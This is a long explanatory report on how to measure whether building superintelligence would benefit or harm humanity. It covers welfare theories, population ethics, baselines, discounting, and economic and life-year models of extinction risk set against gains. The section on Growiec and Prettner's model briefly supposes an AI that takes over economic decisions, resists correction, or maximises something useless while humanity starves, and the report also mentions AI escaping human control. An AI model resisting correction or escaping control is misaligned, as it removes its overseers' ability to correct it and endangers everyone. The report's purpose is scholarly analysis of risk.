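# Measuring Whether Superintelligence Would Benefit or Harm Humanity

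## What a measure of benefit and harm must specify

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether building it would be good for humanity. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely the system is to escape human control, how many diseases it could cure, and who would own it. But two people who accept the same forecast in every detail can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different measures. For example, one may count years of life for people alive today, while the other counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live. A measure is a rule for judging how good or bad an outcome is, and it may yield a number, a ranking, or only a pass or fail.

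Any such rule involves five choices, even if the people who use it never mention them:

- what makes a life go well
- who counts
- how to combine the welfare of different individuals
- which alternative serves as the baseline for comparison
- how to treat time and risk

Philosophers have argued about some of these questions since antiquity without settling them. Leaving them unsettled has done little damage for most practical purposes, but superintelligence makes it more damaging.

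### What makes a life go well

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, or preference theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge or friendship, whose value is not just the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

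Each family of theories faces a standard objection. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that a machine was producing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than experience. Desire theories can explain this, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. They have more trouble with Derek Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The addict satisfies a great many desires but is no better off for it. Desire theorists can reply that only informed desires about one's life as a whole should count, but this implies that John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass,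 is best off counting them. Objective lists avoid these cases but seem elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it.

None of these objections is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the experience machine. A hedonist can say that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so their reluctance to plug into the machine may be a habit that brings them more pleasure.

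Policy has mostly managed without settling which account of well-being is correct. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025) from the research organisation Forethought, explains why. Money, education and health help people on all three accounts, and the things people want tend also to improve their experience. But this agreement depends on present circumstances. A civilisation able to design minds could create beings in constant bliss with no knowledge, friendship or autonomy. A hedonist might consider that future close to ideal, while an objective list theorist might think it had lost nearly everything worthwhile. Such a civilisation could also create beings who feel very little but have all their preferences satisfied. *Theories of well-being* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) suggests that whether our descendants live in a utopia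 or a dystopia may depend on which theory is correct.

The argument assumes that designed minds can have welfare. Without that assumption, the three accounts' conclusions would differ less, but they would still differ, because a superintelligence could presumably offer living humans something close to Nozick's experience machine.

### Who counts

Most philosophers who write about welfare think a single account applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. Counting animals can reverse a judgment about benefit or harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude from the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery each year that the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago, despite gains in human income and health. Digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have welfare of their own, could one day outnumber humans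 and animals together.

A measure must also specify whether and how to count future people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on particular people, often limited to those who exist now. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, whether or not anyone alive today benefits from them. The choice greatly affects how bad extinction is judged to be. If only people alive now count, the loss is about eight billion deaths. An impersonal view adds every life that would otherwise have followed, perhaps over billions of years, which makes even a small risk of extinction very hard to accept.

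In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later. He is open about this restriction and presents the perspective as one of several. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the choice very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier writing on the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that their fate should weigh heavily in decisions today.

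The person-affecting view is intuitively appealing but hard to turn into a consistent ranking of outcomes. Few people believe they do wrong by not having a child who would have been happy. Jan Narveson summarised the idea in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) reviews the attempts to make this consistent and shows how difficult it is. If only people who exist now matter, then a blissful future and a hellish one for people not yet born are equally good. Greaves finds few serious defenders of this version, if any. If adding a person always leaves the world as good as before, then adding her at a welfare level of 5 and adding her at 100 must be equally good, which they plainly are not.

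Another version treats good new lives as neutral and miserable new lives as bad. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that this view implies an empty world is better than one in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people have a terrible disease. A calculation restricted to people alive today can still be informative, but it is hard to defend as the whole answer.

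### How to combine welfare

Even if everyone agreed on what welfare is and whose welfare counts, they would still need a rule for combining it. Four rules come up often. In the formulas, *N* is the number of people and *Q* is their average welfare, where zero means a life that is neither worth living nor not worth living.

On the **total view**, the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare, *N* × *Q*, where *N* is the number of people and *Q* is their average welfare. On the **average view**, it is *Q*. **Critical-level views** subtract a fixed threshold, α, from each person's welfare before summing, which gives *N* × (*Q* − α), so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above α. **Prioritarianism** holds that a given gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. The usual formula applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square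 root, to each person's welfare and sums the results.

*Population Ethics* compares two small worlds, one with 100 people at a welfare level of 10 and one with 200 people at 5. With a critical level of 2 and square roots for the prioritarian rule, the scores are these:

| Rule | World A: 100 people at 10 | World B: 200 people at 5 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
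| Average | 10 | 5 | A |
| Critical level of 2 | 800 | 600 | A |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 316 | 447 | B |

The supporters of the four rules don't dispute any of the facts about the worlds that the table depends on. The scores depend on the rules' parameters as well as the rules themselves. For example, raising the critical level from 2 to 6 gives world B a score of −200, which makes it worse than a world with nobody in it, although everyone in B has a life worth living.

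Prioritarianism also has an adjustable part, the amount of priority it gives to the worse off. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?*, which set out what he called the Priority View, compares an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 145. The unequal outcome has the higher total. It is also slightly better on the square-root rule, which makes it as good as everyone at 145.7. With logarithms instead of square roots, it is only as good as everyone at 141.4, so the equal outcome is better. Parfit left the amount of priority to judgement, so two prioritarians can disagree about the same pair of outcomes.

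All four rules have implications that most people dislike. On the total view, for any excellent world there is a better one in which an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. The prioritarian rule with square-root weighting reaches it with fewer people. A thousand people at a level of 1 tie with A and B on total welfare, but score 1,000 on the prioritarian rule, more than double either. The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it ranks one supremely happy person above ten billion people who are very slightly less happy. Both the average view and critical-level views (with a threshold above zero) imply that adding a few people whose lives are full of suffering can be better than adding many people whose lives are fairly good.

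Variable-value theories, among other compromises, behave like the total view when populations are small and like the average view when they are large. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, class these with the average view as non-additive, meaning that a world's value is not a sum of separate contributions from each individual. One odd result is that the value of a new life today can depend on how well people lived in antiquity.

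Greaves reviews a series of impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several principles that each look compelling alone. She concludes that choosing a rule means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. One could leave that choice open for human populations, which change slowly and which nobody designs. But a developer who can copy digital minds at will has to decide how many to run and how well each should live, and different rules would lead to different decisions.

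### Compared with what?

"Benefit" and "harm" are comparative words. An outcome counts as one or the other only relative to a baseline, the alternative it is compared with, and changing the baseline can reverse the verdict even if everything else stays the same.

In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%.

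If the risk of launching today is held at 20%, expected remaining life is 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. That is 1,080 years more per person than if superintelligence were never built. But the baseline could instead be a launch after five more years of safety research. If that research cut the risk to 5%, life expectancy counted from today would be about 1,178 years, even though about 12% of people would die during the wait at present death rates. Compared with this second baseline, launching today shortens the average person's expected life by 58 years. If the research cut the risk only to 15%, waiting would leave people with about 1,055 years, and launching today would be better. The two options break even if the research cuts the risk to just under 10%.

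Much of the rhetoric about AI risk depends on this choice. Critics have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom prefers the comparison with risky surgery for a fatal disease. A roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but if the world gives up superintelligence, about 170,000 people a day will still die of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom is right that no option is free of risk, but that doesn't make "never" the relevant alternative, since many people who want to slow AI down want superintelligence to arrive later and more safely.

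Some theories build the baseline into the definition of harm. In one that Greaves describes, a person is harmed to the extent that their welfare falls short of the highest level they would have had under any available option. If welfare is measured in expected years of life, the launch in the example harms nobody when the only options are now and never, but harms people by 58 years each when a five-year delay is also an option. Greaves considers this dependence on the available options a problem for the theory, though she notes that some philosophers see it as a virtue. In practice, people applying the theory have to argue about which options are real. A delay that no government could enforce is a poor baseline, and Bostrom stresses that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

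Other baselines lead to different answers. MacAskill compares the future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. By that standard, a future far better than the present can still be a great loss.

### Time and risk

The 97% threshold also holds only if a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now, and only the expected number of years matters.

Someone with a pure time preference cares less about a benefit simply because it comes later. In the choice between launching now and never, applying a discount rate of 3% a year to the two death rates in Bostrom's model lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far off to carry much weight. But when the choice is about timing, Bostrom finds that discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

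The second assumption concerns risk. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Economists model this reluctance with diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. If value diminishes at the rate Bostrom draws from health economics, and future years are not discounted, a life of 1,400 years counts for about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, although it is 35 times as long. Bostrom distinguishes diminishing marginal utility from prioritarianism. Diminishing marginal utility means that a hundred dollars may do a poor person more good than a rich one, whereas a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if the money did both of them equal good.

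When a measure covers humanity as a whole, its treatment of risk can determine what its numbers mean. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles: one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. They add that a gamble can be worth hoping for and still be wrong to choose, for example because it imposes large risks on other people. One problem with maximising expected total welfare, as Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, points out, is that it ranks a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss below a gamble that will almost certainly produce suffering on a far larger scale, provided the gamble carries a minuscule chance of something good enough.

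### Judging an outcome and setting a target

People use measures either to judge which of a few realistic outcomes is better or to set a target for a machine, which then searches through everything it could bring about and picks whatever scores highest. A measure that works well enough for judging can be disastrous as a target, because a powerful search reaches outcomes that nobody had in mind when they chose the measure.

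Forethought makes the danger precise with an argument that starts from a world with a vast number of excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. If every life is raised to the welfare level of the best one, some people gain and nobody loses, so the new world is better by the Pareto principle. If everyone is then replaced with copies of the person who was best off at the start, the welfare levels don't change, so the world is no worse by anonymity, the principle that only welfare levels matter, not who has them. The world of identical copies is therefore better than the original, varied one. Nearly every prominent rule for combining welfare, including all four in the table, satisfies both principles.

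This is only a curiosity when we compare two imaginary worlds. But if a system that can create digital minds from a fixed stock of resources were given it as an instruction, the system would have to find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resource and copy it without end. A sceptic may answer that variety matters only as a means, because it helps people learn and hedges against mistakes about what is valuable. But anyone who values variety as a hedge accepts that the measure might be mistaken, which is already a reason to keep it out of a machine's goals.

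A good standard for judging outcomes can be a poor goal to aim at. Hedonists have long observed that people who try to maximise their own pleasure get less of it than people absorbed in a book or a game. A view about what is good also does not settle what anyone may do to bring it about. Someone can hold a highly elitist account of welfare and still accept a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives. Greaves argues that people who believe in such bans still need some ranking of outcomes, since no plausible morality ignores consequences altogether. MacAskill thinks that most futures would fall far short of the best, but he argues that committing today to one vision of the ideal would be a great mistake because people still have so much to learn. Ordinary indices also fail when institutions under pressure raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

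### Nine criteria

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many measures that could apply to superintelligence. This report discusses nine of them separately because each offers a calculation or test that someone could try, and because they differ on the five choices. A smaller set would leave out much of the disagreement.

- **Consumption and the risk of extinction:** the economist's trade-off between growth and survival.
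- **Years of life for people alive now:** the person-affecting view in its most countable form.
- **Indices of human flourishing:** scores for several sides of life at once, close in spirit to an objective list.
- **What humanity would want on reflection:** what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better, which leaves the account of welfare for them to settle.
- **The power people have to pursue their goals:** what people are able to do, whatever they end up choosing.
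- **Value as a fraction of the best achievable future:** a much more demanding baseline than the present.
- **Total welfare when digital minds count:** the total view with a far larger population, in which replacing humans could come out as an improvement.
- **The amount of suffering:** priority for preventing misery over creating happiness.
- **Consent, rights and fair process:** how an outcome comes about and who agreed to it, which the other eight can leave out entirely.

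## Consumption and the risk of extinction

Economists usually judge a change by how it affects people's consumption, the goods and services they use. Superintelligence could raise consumption enormously, but it could also kill everyone. To compare these outcomes, economists convert consumption into utility, a measure of how much it benefits the person consuming, and estimate how much utility people would lose by dying. By this standard, the technology is worth having if expected utility, including the chance of extinction, is higher with it than without it.

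### Putting a price on survival

The conversion relies on diminishing marginal utility. A curvature parameter, γ (gamma), sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Utility can rise without limit when γ is 1 or less, but it has an upper bound when γ is greater than 1.

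Economists compare consumption with survival using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of a hundred people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US government agencies use figures of about this size when they write safety rules.

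The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied these tools to AI in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and much of what follows depends on this ratio.

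### How long to run the machine

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an advanced AI and choose how many years to run it. Each year raises consumption by 10%, about five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure. To keep the mathematics simple, the model applies all the growth and risk at once, and survivors then live at the new level of consumption forever.

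One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but also brings a 1% chance of extinction. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should continue. As people get richer, each further unit of consumption benefits them less, so a year of life becomes worth more units of consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. In general, it should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

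With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is valuable enough for society to stop the AI. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, a rise of only 57% is enough, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from one more year is equivalent to 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so society should never switch the machine on, regardless of the curvature of utility. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

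The model also leaves out ordinary growth, which would continue without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why the ceiling matters

A simplified example shows where the difference comes from. Consumption, *c*, is measured in multiples of today's level, death has a utility of 0, and a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. In the first case, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which has a curvature of 2, so even infinite consumption raises it only from 6 to 7. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking only when (1 − *p*) × 7 is more than 6, so *p* must be below 1/7, or about 14%.

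Now suppose that utility is 6 + ln *c*, the logarithmic case. A twentyfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to about 9, so the tolerable risk is 1 − 6/9, or one in three. Further growth raises the tolerable risk towards 100%, but slowly. Consumption would have to rise by a factor of nearly 3 × 10²³ to justify a 90% risk.

These two formulas give almost the same results near today's consumption. A 10% pay rise takes the first from 6 to 6.09 and the second from 6 to 6.10. Economists estimate curvature from choices people make at existing incomes, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites such estimates to support a curvature of 1.5. We can only guess whether the same curve holds at a hundred times today's consumption.

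In Jones's second, more realistic model, society takes the risk of extinction once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, growth is 2% and the death rate is 1% a year. The model gives later years less weight. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
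|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. This is exactly half the 1/7 in the illustration, because people would also have grown richer without AI, and most of the benefit of becoming very rich comes from the early gains. In slides from November, Jones (2025) remarks that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone.

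That is why the tolerable risk with γ at 2 rises from 4.9% to 29% between the last two columns, when AI also halves the death rate. Nearly all of this comes from longer life. In the model, each year ahead counts 2% less than the one before, 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for the chance of having died, so the whole future is worth about 50 present years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67, which justifies a 25% risk even if consumption doesn't rise. Longer life has no ceiling in this model, because years gained and years lost are in the same units. Bostrom's calculation in years of life starts from the same fact.

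Caring more about the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate and leaves the death rate unchanged, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction now destroys more value. When AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91%. We can learn little about AI from the 91% figure, because the lower death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth eleven times as much and makes almost any risk look worth taking. The figure also depends on the birth rate staying the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones also checks a case with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, in which doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years doubles the population. In that case, a utilitarian would accept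 a risk of up to 50%.

### A stricter answer, and where it comes from

Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such a system to take over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-makers would hold growth back. They then ask what happens if its goals are wrong, or if its goals start out right but it later resists correction.

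In the baseline, curvature (γ) is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth after the takeover is 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. With γ at 2, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. If extinction is certain but delayed, building the AI is worthwhile only if humanity survives for at least 196 years first. If the danger grows with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build it.

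The gap between 0.28% and the percentages in the table comes mostly from how Growiec and Prettner value life, not from a disagreement about AI. They assign zero utility, the same as death, to a consumption level of 1, rather than fitting their utility function to the value of a statistical life. Their results correspond to a starting consumption level of about 47,000, evidently dollars a year. On that scale, people today already enjoy more than 99% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption instead of six. Resetting the function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, with nothing else changed, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that only an almost perfectly safe system is worth building therefore depends on a value of life far above any that people's behaviour suggests.

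Their case for spending more on safety is stronger, because *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the usual $10 million value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. In the paper's baseline, the existential risk from AI is 1% over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount is zero, typically because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. These estimates don't include any benefit to future generations.

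One can also report danger and money separately, without setting an exchange rate between them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does this for a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. In his main scenario, which takes its risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a policy that puts safety research first, the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Most people could choose between those options without an exchange rate. If the policy had cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%, they would need one, and they would again have to debate the curvature of the utility function.

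### Whose consumption?

All these thresholds assume a representative person who receives the average. Suppose that a hundred people each consume 1 unit, and that AI raises the total to 2,000. Under the logarithmic formula from the illustration, a person consuming the new average of 20 would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. If one owner instead gets the entire increase, the other ninety-nine people are no better off, average utility rises by only about 1%, and the tolerable risk falls to about 1.2%. Accounting for this difference requires adding up each person's utility rather than putting average consumption into the formula.

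*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models the politics that could result. A household can block AI by accepting a permanent loss of some of its consumption. A household that is risk-averse enough does this even when the total gains from AI are positive, because the gains go to the owners of AI companies and it cannot buy shares in the most valuable ones. Economists call such a development efficient because the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If the household could buy those shares, it would stop objecting, provided that blocking AI would reduce its consumption only slightly.

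People also differ in what they stand to lose. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. In Jones's first model with the 2% annual risk, the average American should refuse to switch the machine on, while the poorer person should accept. The model's representative person is an American, and most of humanity consumes much less, so the model implies that most people should be readier to gamble, provided that they share in the growth. Growiec and Prettner worry that the leaders of a few AI companies, whose past successes suggest that they mind risk less than most people do, may in practice take the gamble for everyone.

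### What consumption leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, is a worse guide here than consumption because it includes investment, and an automated economy could invest nearly all its output in more computers and robots. One failure Growiec and Prettner describe is an AI that maximises the output of something people have no use for, such as paperclips. Production could then grow at 30% a year while humanity starved to extinction.

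Human consumption would at least reflect the starvation, but it omits unpaid care, leisure, clean air and friendship, some of which surveys of well-being try to measure. The value of a statistical life includes part of their value, since people who pay to stay alive are paying for everything they enjoy, including their friends. But the models hold that part constant, so if superintelligence left people richer but lonely, or without any say in how the world is run, Jones's formula would count only the gain in wealth. The only disaster in his models is human extinction, which they treat as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, so a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people reject this equivalence and that rejecting it would lower the tolerable risk.

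*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) objects to growth as a goal. It argues that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth worsens social, environmental and existential risks, and it proposes replacing maximising with satisficing, or aiming for enough. A standard economist who sets γ at 2 or 3 already partly agrees, at least for rich countries, because at those values further consumption adds very little to welfare there.

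A more basic difficulty is that statisticians need prices to add different goods together, and prices fall as goods become abundant. Suppose that people today spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on land. AI then multiplies the quantity of manufactured goods by 100, while the amount of land and the share of income spent on each stay the same. Consumption rises about 50-fold at the old prices but only doubles at the new ones, because manufactured goods are now nearly free. Statistical agencies often take the geometric mean of the two figures, which here gives a tenfold rise. Under the logarithmic formula, the tolerable risk of extinction is about 40% with the first figure, 10% with the second and 28% with the third, although people have exactly the same things in all three cases.

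## Years of life for people alive now

Counting years of life puts what people could gain from superintelligence and what they could lose in the same unit, so neither needs a price. The simplest version of this measure adds up the years that everyone alive today can expect to live and ranks the options by the total. It takes a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist, and it assumes that more life is better for the person living it. By this measure, launching superintelligence can count as a benefit even when the launch is very dangerous.

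### Adjusting for quality

Most people would rather have a year of good health than a year of severe pain, so health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), multiplying each year of life by a weight for its quality. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead, and it can be negative for states that people consider worse than death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

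Researchers find the weights by asking people to make hypothetical choices. In a time trade-off, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular illness. Someone who answers seven gives the illness a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, they describe a treatment that will either cure the illness or kill the patient at once, and find the highest risk of death the person would accept. If that is 15%, the weight is 0.85.

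The weights depend partly on who answers. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health, which implies a weight of about 0.92 or more for their current health. People who made decisions for these patients underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time.

### Now or never

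The standard gamble has the same form as Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, where the highest acceptable risk was about 97%. He estimates that people have 40 years left without superintelligence by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year without ageing would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

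The general version of the calculation uses *x* for the risk that the launch kills everyone, and four other quantities:

- *m*₀, the yearly risk of death without superintelligence
- *m*₁, the yearly risk of death after a successful launch
- *q*₀, the quality of life without superintelligence
- *q*₁, the quality of life after a successful launch

When the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. People can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ QALYs without superintelligence and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with it. The second is larger when

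*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀)

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The table shows how it changes if success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself can't be cured, or if success also makes life better.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
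| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The last two columns go beyond what health economists can measure. Full health has a weight of 1, so a life now rated 0.8 can improve by at most a quarter on the standard scale, which would raise the 33% to 47%. A life ten times as good would have to be better in ways that no patient survey has asked about.

The formula also assumes that every survivor gets the longer life. A reader raised this in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper. If only a tenth of survivors lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25%.

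### How long to wait

Bostrom next compares launching now with launching later. In this model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Another year of waiting costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people who would otherwise have reached the launch. But it also raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which is a tenth more, so waiting is well worth it. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year raises the chance of success only from 81% to 83%, which barely makes up for the deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

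(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. Here that takes 9.4 years. The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the risk is soon low, and also if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. With no safety progress at all, launching at once gives more expected years than never launching, even at a risk of 95%.

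Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
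| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay at first, because the years people would have had anyway become a larger share of what is at stake. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. But if success also makes life twice as good, waiting postpones that improvement, which matters more at a higher discount rate. The same change then shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

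A better life after success is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be. This is because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to succeed at all, and safety research makes success more likely.

Diminishing value works in the other direction and reduces the acceptable risk. In surveys about length of life, people usually value a span of years in proportion to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74. As an illustration, applying 0.74 to the choice between now and never lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. If success adds only 20 years, it falls from 33% to 26%. As with the curvature of utility in consumption, nobody knows whether a pattern found in ordinary lifetimes would hold for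 a life of 1,400 years.

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest and that these adjustments don't overturn the basic result. This holds for the cases in the table, but not when safety research is very slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, it is best to launch at once if future years count in full. With a 3% discount rate, it is best to wait 142 years, by which time practically everyone alive today would be dead. If life after success is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

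The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. It gives people an average of 40 more years of life by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough that their risk is still low. During a five-year wait, about 4% of people would die, whereas the model implies 12%. This difference reverses some of the model's results, including the earlier one that launching at once is better than waiting five years to cut the risk from 20% to 15%. With actual death rates, waiting gives about 1,150 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 for launching at once. Using 0.8% in the formula for the best launch date lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to about 20, or somewhat less because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age.

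### Why a short pause at the end

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a constant rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. They can then test that system before releasing it and perhaps use it to help with the research, but progress will presumably slow once they have solved the easiest problems. Bostrom assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

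On these assumptions, the first 16 months of a pause almost halve the risk, while about 3% of people die in the model, so he usually favours a short pause at this stage. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 80% it is 2.2 years.

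Across the scenarios, the best pause is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom assumes that progress slows at these points, so the lengths depend heavily on that assumption. The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for any particular length, because it requires only that researchers learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors.

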